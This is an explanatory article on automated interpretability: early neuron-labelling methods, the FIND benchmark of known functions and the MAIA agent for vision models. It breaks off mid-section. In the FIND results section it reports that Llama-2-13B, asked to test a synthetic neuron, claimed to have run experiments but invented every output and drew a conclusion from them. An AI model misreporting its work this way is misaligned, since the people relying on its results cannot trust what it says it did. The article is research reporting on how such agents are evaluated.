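# The FIND benchmark and the MAIA interpretability agent

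## Automatic explanations of neurons and the problem of checking them

FIND and MAIA are two research projects in automated interpretability, the use of AI systems to explain what happens inside other AI systems. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems can explain functions whose true behaviour the researchers already know. MAIA, which followed in 2024 from some of the same researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is an agent that runs its own experiments on parts of vision models. Both projects build on earlier work that described single components of neural networks in words. By 2023 that work had produced hundreds of thousands of descriptions but no reliable way to tell good ones from bad ones.

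### Units and their descriptions

A neural network consists of layers of simple components called units, or neurons. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a number of its own, called its activation on that input. In a language model, a unit has an activation for every token (a word or a piece of one). In an image network, a unit often produces a small map of values across the picture, which researchers can average into one number. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units. Engineers do not choose what each unit is for, so anyone who wants to know what a unit does has to work it out from how it behaves after training.

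A description, or label, is a short text that states which inputs make a unit respond. Good descriptions can be quite specific. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in a scene classifier that responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass with no animal nearby. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has a unit that responds to "together" only after "get". *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) takes this example from the OpenAI study discussed below. Other units have no short description, or need several. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that a language model represents more concepts than it has units, so unrelated concepts share a unit. Such a unit is called polysemantic, and a true description of it might have to read "mentions of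 Socrates, and also of Los Angeles".

In its 2023 project announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI pointed out that inspecting units by hand is too slow for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The company's motive was safety, since examining the inside of a model might reveal whether it relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception, which its outputs may not show. Vision researchers had already found more modest uses for automatic descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues used them to find units that respond to human faces in networks trained on images with the faces blurred, and they made an image classifier more robust by deleting units that responded to misleading text in the pictures.

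### Labelling in one pass

An early automatic method, Network Dissection (2017), compared each unit with a fixed list of concepts, using images in which people had labelled every pixel. It could report only concepts on that list. MILAN, a method by Hernandez and colleagues, removed this restriction.

MILAN first runs a large set of images through the network and keeps the 15 that activate the unit most, each with a mask that marks the region where the activation was high. These are the unit's exemplars. To learn how people talk about such sets, the researchers showed the exemplars of about 20,000 units from seven vision models to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, three workers per unit, and asked what the marked regions had in common. On the resulting 60,000 descriptions they trained two models. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for the exemplars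 E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would give d for any unit at all. MILAN then draws up 50 candidates that are likely given the exemplars and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The second term lowers a description's score if people use it for many different things, which is how MILAN produces labels as specific as "splashes of water".

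The researchers tested MILAN on networks left out of its training data. They compared its labels with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. Some of MILAN's labels were wrong, such as one that described brass instruments as noodle dishes. Others were vague ("similar color patterns") or incomplete, such as one that left out cupcakes for a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

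*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without human descriptions by using CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. CLIP rates every image in a collection against every concept in a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. The method then gives each unit the concept whose ratings best match the unit's activations. It labelled all the units in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in four minutes.

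Automatic explanation grew in scale when it was applied to text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to describe all 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers (48 layers of 6,400 units). *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each unit responded to each token. For each unit, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens and their activations, and GPT-4 replied with a short description.

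The scoring was the more original part. A second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, received the description and some excerpts without their activations, and had to predict the unit's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and around 0 if the description doesn't help. Most units are inactive on most text, so a random sample would leave the simulator almost nothing to predict, and the team added excerpts that activated the unit strongly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the sample as ten excerpts per unit, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

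The scores were low, with an average of 0.15, as Pichat and colleagues report, and scores were lower in the deeper layers. OpenAI counted "over 1,000" units with a score of at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues put the number at 1,700, or between 0.3% and 0.6% of the total. OpenAI said that most of these well-explained units were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise on a random sample of units, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and got an average of 0.12.

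The low scores are partly due to the units themselves. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), describe a further experiment in which the OpenAI team searched one layer for weighted combinations of units and adjusted each combination until its description scored well. The combinations averaged 0.72, compared with 0.15 for single units in the same layer. Because the team adjusted the combinations to raise this score, the 0.72 is inflated, but it suggests that GPT-4 could describe a pattern when there was a describable one to find. All of these numbers date from 2023 and come from models long since superseded, but Zhang and Wang still called the method the standard pipeline in October 2026.

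### Correlations that nobody has tested

MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and OpenAI's basic pipeline all label neurons in one pass. The describer gets a fixed set of results and cannot request more. If the exemplars are fifteen photographs of cows in a field, the labels "grass", "cows", "farmland" and "grass near animals" fit about equally well. A picture of an empty lawn or of a cow on a beach would help distinguish between these labels, but nothing ensures that the top exemplars include one. OpenAI conceded that even its high-scoring descriptions might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, "since they are simply describing a correlation".

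Huang and colleagues measured how inaccurate such descriptions could be. They drew 300 units at random from the 1,700 with scores of 0.8 or more, so they were testing OpenAI's best descriptions. They read each description as a strict claim that the unit's activation is above zero on every string the description covers and on no other string. To test the first part of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the unit responded. To test the second, they searched a large body of text for strings to which the unit responded and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. Over 95% of the test sentences passed a manual check.

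On average, units activated on 64% of the strings their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings that activated the units (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random units. The descriptions were therefore informative but often wrong. A unit labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and one labelled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not magenta. OpenAI's score did not help identify the better descriptions within this group. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, though every unit already scored above 0.8, which left little variation for a correlation to show.

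A description can get a near-perfect score and still be half wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "year 2000 and 2001". The simulator's error shows only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^5, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the error goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time. Catching it reliably requires deliberately testing text that contains "2001".

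The test is harsh in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero as a response. OpenAI claimed only that a score of 0.8 means the description accounts for most of a unit's strongest activations. A description could be accurate about the strong responses and still miss many weak ones, which might excuse some of the low recall. It excuses much less of the imprecision, since a word that clearly fits the description but produces no activation is an error by either standard.

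Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described units affect GPT-2 XL's output by swapping activations between prompts. For example, the model is given "The year after 2023 is", but one unit is set to the activation it has when the prompt mentions 2000. If that unit carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The researchers did this for groups of units whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, time expressions or places. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, choosing units by their descriptions changed the output about as much as choosing them at random. Choosing units by their measured correlation with the relevant words worked far better, which shows that the descriptions had missed influential units. OpenAI never promised that its descriptions would identify such units. They cover what a unit responds to, and the company said openly that they leave out effects further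 down the network, though anyone who wants to edit a model or find the part of it that behaves badly needs to know those effects.

### Real units come without an answer key

Huang and colleagues could show that a description was inaccurate, but they could not give the accurate one, which nobody can do for a unit in a real network. A low score is therefore hard to interpret. GPT-4 may have missed a simple rule, or the unit may not follow one; Lee and colleagues suspected that both happen. The vagueness of ordinary language adds to the difficulty. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food.

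Researchers had used substitutes for the ground truth, meaning the true behaviour of the thing under study. MILAN was 
evaluated by its agreement with people, but they saw the same top exemplars as the program and could be misled by the same coincidence. Oikarinen and Weng used the last layer of an image classifier, where each unit stands for a class and the class name, such as "sea lion", can serve as the right answer. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53 for textual similarity to the class name, MILAN 0.28 and Network Dissection 0.30. MILAN had clearly beaten Network Dissection on agreement with people, but the two were about level here, so the ranking of methods depended on the measure. The test also covers only the layer where automatic descriptions aren't needed, because the engineers chose the classes themselves.

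Bills and colleagues also made a set of "neuron puzzles", activation patterns written by hand to follow a chosen rule, so a description could be judged right or wrong by comparing it with the rule. Lee and colleagues used the puzzles to compare ways of prompting GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but they had only 19 puzzles, and the differences they found were of borderline statistical significance.

### Experiments and known answers

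Two remedies had been proposed by the end of 2023. The first was to let the describer experiment. OpenAI had taken a step in this direction by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own description and then revise the description in light of the unit's activations on them, which raised scores. The company hoped that models would eventually "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses", as a human researcher does. An interpretability agent is a language model built around that loop. It has black-box access to the unit, which means that it can feed in inputs and see the outputs but not the workings in between. It picks an input, looks at the activation, revises its description and picks the next input, until it settles on a final description. If the unit responds to cows in fields, for example, the agent can test an image of an empty lawn. MAIA applies this idea to vision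 models. The loop takes more compute than a single pass, and OpenAI already called its own procedure "quite compute intensive". The agent must also choose its experiments well, because one that tests only images of cows in fields will learn no more than MILAN did.

It is easiest to judge whether agents use that freedom well when the right answer is known. The second remedy provided one by testing describers on systems that researchers had built to behave in a known way. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early case, a one-pass method from Microsoft Research that was tested on artificial text modules, each of which rated how close a text was to a chosen phrase such as "contains sarcasm". The method recovered the right phrase 88% of the time, but it drew its example texts from the dataset that had supplied the phrases, which probably made the task easier. FIND extends the approach to more than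 2,000 functions, some of them made to imitate polysemantic units. Such tests are less realistic, because a function specified in a line or two of code or instructions has a short, correct description by construction, and many real units may not.

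## The FIND benchmark and how language-model agents scored on it in 2023

FIND, short for Function Interpretation and Description, is a collection of 2,275 small programs, each built to follow a known rule. An AI system being tested gets black-box access to each program and must describe its rule. Schwettmann and colleagues modelled the programs on behaviour that earlier studies found inside real neural networks.

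### The functions

The benchmark has 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters and 275 on words and names. The numeric functions are mostly textbook ones (straight lines, square roots, sine waves, steps) with a random scale and offset. The researchers then made many of them harder in one of four ways, each of which affects about 15% of the functions:

- Composition adds or multiplies two functions, as in (ax + b) + |x|.
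- Noise adds a random amount to the output, so the same input can give different results.
- Corruption replaces the function on part of the number line with random values close to the function's average. The corrupted part is often a stretch of 5 to 20 units, and the agent has to find where it starts and ends.
- Approximation swaps the formula for a small neural network trained to imitate it.

Of the string functions, 300 perform a single operation, such as reversing the letters, and 700 chain operations. One of the chains replaces the last letter of a word with the next letter of the alphabet and then reverses the result, which turns "apple" into "applf" and then "flppa".

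An ordinary program can't easily tell whether "garden" has anything to do with botany, so for the 275 functions on words the researchers had a language model play the part of the network component. They used Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023. For 140 of the functions, a hidden instruction tells Vicuna to answer 1 if the input relates to a chosen concept, such as plants or Greek mythology, and 0 if it does not. The function's output is

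s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to the answers 1 and 0. This number between 0 and 1 serves as the activation of a synthetic neuron, an artificial stand-in for a unit. Another 60 synthetic neurons respond to either of two concepts, in imitation of polysemantic units.

An agent could lose marks for accurately describing some of the synthetic neurons, because the answer key is the instruction that Vicuna received, and Vicuna follows some instructions better than others. The researchers checked each of the 140 concepts with ten words that people had associated with it and ten words from other concepts. The average output was 0.85 for the matching words and 0.08 for the others. But the neuron for hiking averaged only 0.38 on hiking words, and the neuron for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.71 on words from other concepts.

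Vicuna also runs the last 75 functions, which apply a factual relation, such as country to capital or gemstone to colour. There are 25 relations, and each comes in a plain version and two versions with an exception. For example, one capital-city function returns "undefined" for countries in Asia, and another for countries in South America. Vicuna gave the correct output 91.2% of the time.

### The agent at work

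The researchers tested four chat models as agents, none of them trained for the task: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and two sizes of Meta's Llama-2. Each model got a command that runs the hidden function on a list of inputs and returns the outputs. In the prompt, the researchers told the model what kind of input the function takes, encouraged it to test a wide range, and warned it of complications, such as a second concept or a region where the usual rule fails. The model could run any number of rounds of tests before writing its description. For numeric and string functions, it also had to write Python code that reproduced the function.

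In one published run, GPT-4 tests a synthetic neuron for road transport. It starts with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" gets a high output (0.98). The next list includes "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001). GPT-4 writes that the function seems to favour transport and tries "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (0.0004). After a last round with "motorcycle", "scooter", "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship", it describes the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles. Its tests of boats and aircraft ruled out vehicles in general. The run took 25 words and four rounds, close to GPT-4's average of 4.1 rounds per function.

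### How FIND scores a description

FIND checks code by running it. For numeric functions, the researchers compared the agent's code g with the true function f for inputs between −128 and 128 and computed the normalised mean squared error,

NMSE = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

where E stands for the average over the inputs. Perfect code scores 0, and code that always returns zero scores 1. An error below 0.1 counts as a success. This is a lenient standard for functions with a large offset, because the offset inflates the denominator. Take a sine wave that swings 5 units above and below the value 20. Code that returned 20 for every input would score 0.03 and pass, though it misses the wave entirely. For string functions the standard is much stricter: the agent's code has to produce exactly the right output on test strings, of which there are ten per function.

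Descriptions in words are harder to check, so the researchers devised a "unit test", a term borrowed from software testing. A judge model reads the agent's description and picks which of three input-output pairs matches it. One pair comes from the described function, and the other two come from other functions of the same type. If the description is "maps countries to capitals", the judge might choose between Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For synthetic neurons, the judge sees only three inputs, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU", and picks the one that fits. Each function gets ten such tests, and its score is the share that the judge gets right.

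The judge is another copy of Vicuna-13B, which the researchers trained on 30,000 examples of the task. They preferred it to GPT-4 because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI might withdraw the version they used. When they gave the judge correct descriptions, it picked the right pair 95.6% of the time for strings, 98.1% for synthetic neurons and 99.8% for relations. GPT-4 was slightly less accurate, and Vicuna without the extra training was close to chance. The comparison somewhat favors the trained judge, because its training examples used correct descriptions of the same functions.

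More reassuringly, people largely agreed with the judge on which descriptions were better. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took the same tests, using GPT-4's descriptions of 25 synthetic neurons and 25 relations. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.90 for neurons and 0.89 for relations. The researchers did not run this check for string functions, which they thought might require special expertise.

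Even a useless description gets a third of the tests right by chance, so unit-test scores make the descriptions look better than they are. If every description either let the judge answer all ten tests correctly or gave it no help, a score of 0.56 would mean that only about a third of the descriptions were useful.

### GPT-4 and the weaker models

GPT-4 was the best agent on every type of function, as the scores from Schwettmann and colleagues show:

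| Agent | Numeric (code) | Strings (code) | Strings (unit test) | Synthetic neurons (unit test) | Relations (unit test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

On string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.23 for its code and 0.82 for its descriptions. Part of the gap may come from programming mistakes, but the unit test used to score descriptions is also much more forgiving. If a function reverses a word and then changes every "a" to "b", the description "reverses the word" is incomplete, and code based on it would fail on "apple". The judge could still tell that "apple" → "elppb" fits that description better than a pair from a function that capitalises.

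Both Llama-2 models scored at chance on strings and synthetic neurons, often because they never ran the experiment. Given a synthetic neuron for journalism, Llama-2-13B wrote that it had tested a diverse set of words, made up all the outputs, including 0.8 for "dog" and 0.4 for "tree", and concluded that the function responds to physical objects. The researchers tried several prompts to stop this and reported results for the best one. Llama-2 still beat GPT-3.5 on relations, so a loose guess about real-world facts may earn some credit there.

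The most widely repeated result is that the best agent fails to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Gordon (2024) gave the figure as "almost half" in MIT's announcement of the project, *AI agents help explain other AI systems*. Schwettmann and colleagues do not explain how they calculated it, and it does not obviously follow from their table. If each type of function is weighted by its number of functions, GPT-4's failure rate is 68% with the code score for strings and 42% with the unit test. If the four types are weighted equally, the rates are about 52% and 38%. These are rough conversions, since a unit-test score is not a share of functions. The 48% is best read as a loose summary, because the failure rate depends heavily on which score is used.

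### Agents against one-pass labelling

Gordon also wrote that the agents outperform existing approaches to interpretability. The experiments on synthetic neurons and relations allow a direct check of this claim, because the researchers ran each model in three ways. In the agent condition, the model had to choose every input itself. In the one-pass condition, named after MILAN, it saw only ten exemplars with their outputs. In the combined condition, it started from the same ten exemplars and could then experiment.

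| Model | Neurons: agent | Neurons: one pass | Neurons: both | Relations: agent | Relations: one pass | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The claim is wrong for synthetic neurons, where GPT-4 scored 0.56 as an agent and 0.89 in one pass. Schwettmann and colleagues describe this difference as "a small improvement". GPT-4 did slightly better as an agent on relations, but the four-point gap across 75 functions could easily be due to chance.

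The one-pass condition had a large advantage, however. Its ten exemplars came from lists that people had written for each function, and two of them always fitted the function. For a neuron that responds to spiders, the model would see two spider-related words with high outputs and eight other words with low ones, which nearly reveals the answer. Real one-pass methods also start from inputs that activate the unit, but they have to search a large dataset to find them. The agent had neither the lists nor a dataset to search.

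A fairer comparison is between one-pass labelling and the combined condition, because the model sees the same exemplars in both but can run experiments only in the second. On synthetic neurons, experiments added nothing to GPT-4's score and seven points to GPT-3.5's. On relations, they raised GPT-4's score from 0.74 to 0.92. Two examples probably leave a relation more ambiguous than a concept. For instance, France → Paris and Japan → Tokyo fit both "capital" and "largest city", and an agent can tell which is right by testing Australia, whose largest city is not its capital. The weaker models gained little or nothing on relations, so the benefit seems to depend on how well a model experiments.

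The agents' main weakness on synthetic neurons was a narrow search. They tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a neuron that responds to arachnids or the New York Times. Until some word produces a high output, the agent has nothing to guide its next choice. If one everyday word in 200 activated a neuron, an agent that tried 25 everyday words at random would see no response 88% of the time. The run on the road transport neuron went well because GPT-4's first list included "car". Choosing informative inputs has remained a weak point of newer models. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) found that an algorithm that selects the most informative query beat a language-model agent by up to 22 percentage points.

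### Wrong descriptions that pass

Some descriptions that pass FIND's tests are clearly wrong or incomplete. One of the published GPT-4 runs concerns the numeric function

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2.

The function is flat at 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and is flat again at 0.7. GPT-4 searched sensibly for the drop. It tried a few widely spaced values, noticed that the output changed between −50 and 50, and then tested every whole number in that range. The outputs included 9.7 at 0, 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. But GPT-4 reported that the function falls between −6 and 0, and its code returns 0.7 for every input above 0. It also reported some noise in the drop, though the function has none.

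This answer passes. The squared difference between the code and the function adds up to about 97 between −6 and 0 and about 424 above 0, for a total of about 521. The square of the function adds up to about 12,600 over the whole range, so the error is 521/12,600, or about 0.041, well under the limit of 0.1. (This is a new calculation from the two published formulas; Schwettmann and colleagues do not report it.) By the same calculation, code with a sharp step from 9.7 to 0.7 would pass even if the step were 15 units from the true drop.

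The unit test has a similar weakness with relations that have exceptions. Suppose a function maps countries to capitals but returns "undefined" for South American ones, and the agent describes it as "maps countries to capitals". Only two of the ten tests use South American countries. The description fits the other eight, so it scores at least 0.8 with a reliable judge. It may score higher, because the judge could still choose Peru → undefined if the alternatives don't involve a country.

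Schwettmann and colleagues report that GPT-4 missed the exceptions "in almost all cases", although the prompt had told it to look for them. It even scored slightly higher on functions with exceptions than on the plain versions. An agent could do very well on relations without finding any exceptions. If it identified all 25 relations and the judge had to guess whenever a test involved an exception, it would score 1.0 on the 25 plain functions and 0.87 on the other 50. Its average would be 0.91, almost the same as GPT-4's best result of 0.92. The researchers suggested including more tests that involve the exceptions. They had also tried having GPT-4 compare descriptions directly with the correct ones, but it rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the version with the exception.

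Missed exceptions matter because in a real model an exception may be what an auditor is looking for, such as a group of people for whom the model works badly because of biased training data. Tamar Rott Shaham, who led the project with Schwettmann, told Gordon that agents overlook such details probably because they sample too little in the regions where they occur. That would explain the failures on the capital-city functions, where an agent that never tries Peru or Argentina cannot find the exception. But on the tanh function, GPT-4 tested every whole number around the drop and then described its own data incorrectly, a mistake that more experiments would not have corrected.

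Schwettmann and colleagues present FIND as a test of skills that are "necessary, but not sufficient" for explaining real models. All its problems are black-box, whereas most interpretability research also examines a network's internals, for example to trace how several components carry out a computation together. The researchers hoped to add problems of that kind later. Agents also get no credit for discovering behaviour that nobody planned. If Vicuna's neuron for mathematics responded more strongly to men than to women, an agent that noticed would have found a real bias but would not score higher. In the researchers' view, the ultimate test of an interpretability method is whether it produces insights about real models that people can act on, and FIND does not measure that.

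## MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on vision models

The agents in FIND often failed because they had no information about which inputs would produce a response. MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, usually begins with photographs that strongly activate the unit it is studying, then makes new images to find out why. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built it around GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. Their paper, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, compares MAIA's labels with those of one-pass methods and human experts.

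### How MAIA runs an experiment

GPT-4V interacts with the vision model only by writing short Python programs. The researchers' software runs each program and returns the results before GPT-4V writes the next one. The programs rely on two ready-made sets of functions, which the researchers describe to GPT-4V at the start.

The first set, the System class, gives access to the unit. A program specifies the vision model, the layer and the unit's number, and passes in a list of images. For each image, the class returns the unit's highest activation anywhere in the image and a copy of the image with everything darkened except the region that caused the response.

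The second set, the Tools class, supplies images and helps MAIA interpret them:

- The exemplar tool finds the 15 images that activate the unit most in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- The image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, makes pictures from text that MAIA writes.
- The image editor, InstructPix2Pix, changes something in a generated picture, so that MAIA can compare the activations before and after.
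- The description tool shows images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which describes the highlighted regions or what they have in common. The copy knows nothing about MAIA's hypotheses, so they can't influence what it sees.
- The log stores the results that MAIA chooses to keep. MAIA cannot look up unlogged results later.

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an announcement from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), describes MAIA's work on one unit. The exemplars show people in formal clothes, with close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA proposes that the unit responds to facial expressions, chins or neckties. The exemplars can't distinguish between these hypotheses because the features appear together. MAIA therefore generates an image of a face and uses the editor to add a bow tie, which raises the unit's activation. The face and chin were already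 there, so this result favours neckwear.

MAIA can test how far the pattern extends with further images, such as a pet or a child wearing a bow tie. When MAIA is confident in a hypothesis, it writes a longer description and a short label. In their prompt, the researchers give "grass surrounding animals" as an example of a suitable label and ask for several labels if the unit responds to several distinct concepts.

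### Predictive evaluation

Nobody knows the correct label for a unit in a real network, so Rott Shaham and colleagues measured how well each label predicted the unit's activation on new images. Their predictive evaluation has four steps:

1. For each label, GPT-4 writes seven image prompts that fit it and seven neutral ones that have nothing to do with it. For "intricate masks", a fitting prompt might be "a Venetian mask" and a neutral one "a red bus".
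2. The researchers pool the prompts from all the labelling methods. With three methods, each unit has a pool of 42.
3. A second copy of GPT-4 takes one label at a time and picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
4. DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, draws the chosen prompts, and the researchers record the unit's average activation on the matching images and on the neutral ones.

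A good label should produce a high average activation on matching images and a low one on neutral images. Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. Rott Shaham and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to trains or dogs, which one method labels only "trains". If another method's label mentions dogs, the pool contains prompts about dogs, and GPT-4 may pick some of them as neutral prompts for "trains". Suppose the unit's activation is 10 for any train or dog and 0 for everything else, and two of the seven neutral images show dogs. The neutral average for "trains" is then 20/7, or about 2.9, while the neutral average for a label that mentions both concepts can be 0.

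The gap between the two averages reveals the omission, since it falls from 10 to 7.1 for "trains", while the average on matching images is 10 for both labels. But if every method misses the dogs, the pool may contain no dogs, and "trains" would then get a perfect score. The test can therefore rank labels, but a high score does not show that a label is complete. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends on the methods producing relevant prompts.

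### Results on real units

The researchers drew 100 units from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the part of CLIP that processes images. They compared MAIA with MILAN, a one-pass method. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the units, using MAIA's tools and instructions. They typically ran seven rounds of experiments per unit, and as many as 39 on the hardest.

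Rott Shaham and colleagues emphasise the average on matching images, on which MAIA beat MILAN in all three models. Counting the neutral images as well leaves the ranking unchanged in ResNet-152 and CLIP. The gaps in this table are new calculations from the published averages:

| Labels from | ResNet-152: matching images | ResNet-152: gap | CLIP: gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 | 1.57 | 1.05 |
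| MAIA | 3.50 | 2.17 | 1.66 |
| Experts | 4.15 | 2.81 | 1.40 |

MAIA clearly beat MILAN on both models. It did worse than the experts on ResNet-152 and slightly better on CLIP, but the experts labelled so few units that the difference on CLIP could be due to chance.

MAIA also beat MILAN on DINO, although the published figures contain an apparent error. MAIA's published average on neutral images is 0.54, but the results for individual layers, weighted by the number of units, average about −0.22. (Units in DINO can have negative activations.) With the recalculated figure, MAIA's gap is 2.15, compared with 1.35 for MILAN. The experts' published averages don't match their layer results either. The published averages give a gap of 2.20 and the layer results give 3.30, so the experts were ahead of MAIA by either 0.05 or 1.15.

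MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes mostly from units late in the networks. In ResNet-152, the last group of layers accounts for almost all of it. The average gap there was 5.36 for MAIA and 3.37 for MILAN, while in the first three groups after the initial layer the two methods were within 0.06 of each other. A single sampled layer or group also accounts for more than three quarters of the advantage in DINO and in CLIP. This is partly because some layers have much larger activations than others and dominate a simple average. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still beat MILAN when they adjusted for scale.

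The method may also be a poor fit for early layers, where units tend to respond to simple features such as edges and colours. These are hard to isolate by asking for a picture of a particular object. The experts also struggled with early layers, and in two early groups of ResNet-152 layers, the images that matched their labels activated the units less than the neutral images did.

Another experiment tested whether people could use labels to predict how a unit would behave. Their accuracy varied with the source of the labels, from 57% to 70% for CLIP's units and from 48% to 81% for DINO's.

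### Synthetic neurons for images

To test MAIA against known answers, the researchers built 85 synthetic neurons, much as FIND had done for words. Each neuron combines two existing programs. Grounded DINO, an object detector unrelated to the DINO model above, searches an image for whatever a text prompt specifies, and SAM outlines anything the detector finds. A neuron for "tail" returns the image with the tails highlighted, and its activation is the detector's confidence that a tail is present.

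About half of the neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes or pizza. Others imitate polysemantic units by responding to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. The rest are conditional and respond to one concept only if another is present, such as a dog if there is also a leash. An agent could easily mislabel the dog-and-leash neuron as "dogs" if it never tested a dog without a leash.

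Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the true concept and two labels from different sources, and chose the label that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' label to MILAN's in 83% of trials. The experts had labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so the three percentages don't all cover the same neurons.

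So MAIA was about as good as the experts on these neurons, but the test doesn't show how often either was right. If the true concept is "dog, if a leash is present", a judge will prefer "dogs" to "outdoor scenes", though both labels omit the leash. FIND's unit tests have the same weakness when a description omits an exception. The neurons are also simpler than many real units, since they can represent only what the detector recognises. Rott Shaham and colleagues say they could not imitate units that respond to a pattern of spokes around a centre, whether in flower petals or bicycle wheels.

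### How much the experiments add

MAIA's lead over MILAN may owe as much to GPT-4V as to the experiments, because MILAN uses a much older and weaker model to describe images. A better comparison keeps GPT-4V and takes away the experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues did this for the quarter of the units that experts had labelled, by limiting MAIA to the exemplar tool. They also tried replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3. The table shows the gap between matching and neutral images, again newly calculated from the published averages:

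| Images available to MAIA | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars only | 1.99 | 1.85 | 0.44 |
| Generated with Stable Diffusion | 2.23 | 2.21 | 1.87 |
| Generated with DALL-E 3 | 3.11 | 2.15 | 2.44 |

Generating images with Stable Diffusion helped a great deal on CLIP but only modestly on the other two models. With about 25 units per model, the modest gains could be due to chance. MAIA did worse when it could generate images but not see exemplars, so starting from real photographs is also useful.

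Rott Shaham and colleagues take the improvement with DALL-E 3 as a sign that the quality of MAIA's tools may limit it more than its ability to use them. DALL-E 3 follows instructions more faithfully, but it also generated the images for the predictive evaluation. An agent that experiments with DALL-E 3 therefore learns how the unit responds to the same style of image that the researchers will use to test the agent's label. Some of the improvement may come from that overlap, and a test on photographs would help separate the two effects.

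### Finding misleading cues and biases

The researchers also tried MAIA on a practical problem. They trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, to recognise four dog breeds in computer-generated pictures. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared with a particular background, such as snow or a beach, so the classifier could learn to rely on the background. The test pictures paired breeds and backgrounds differently, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 73.1%.

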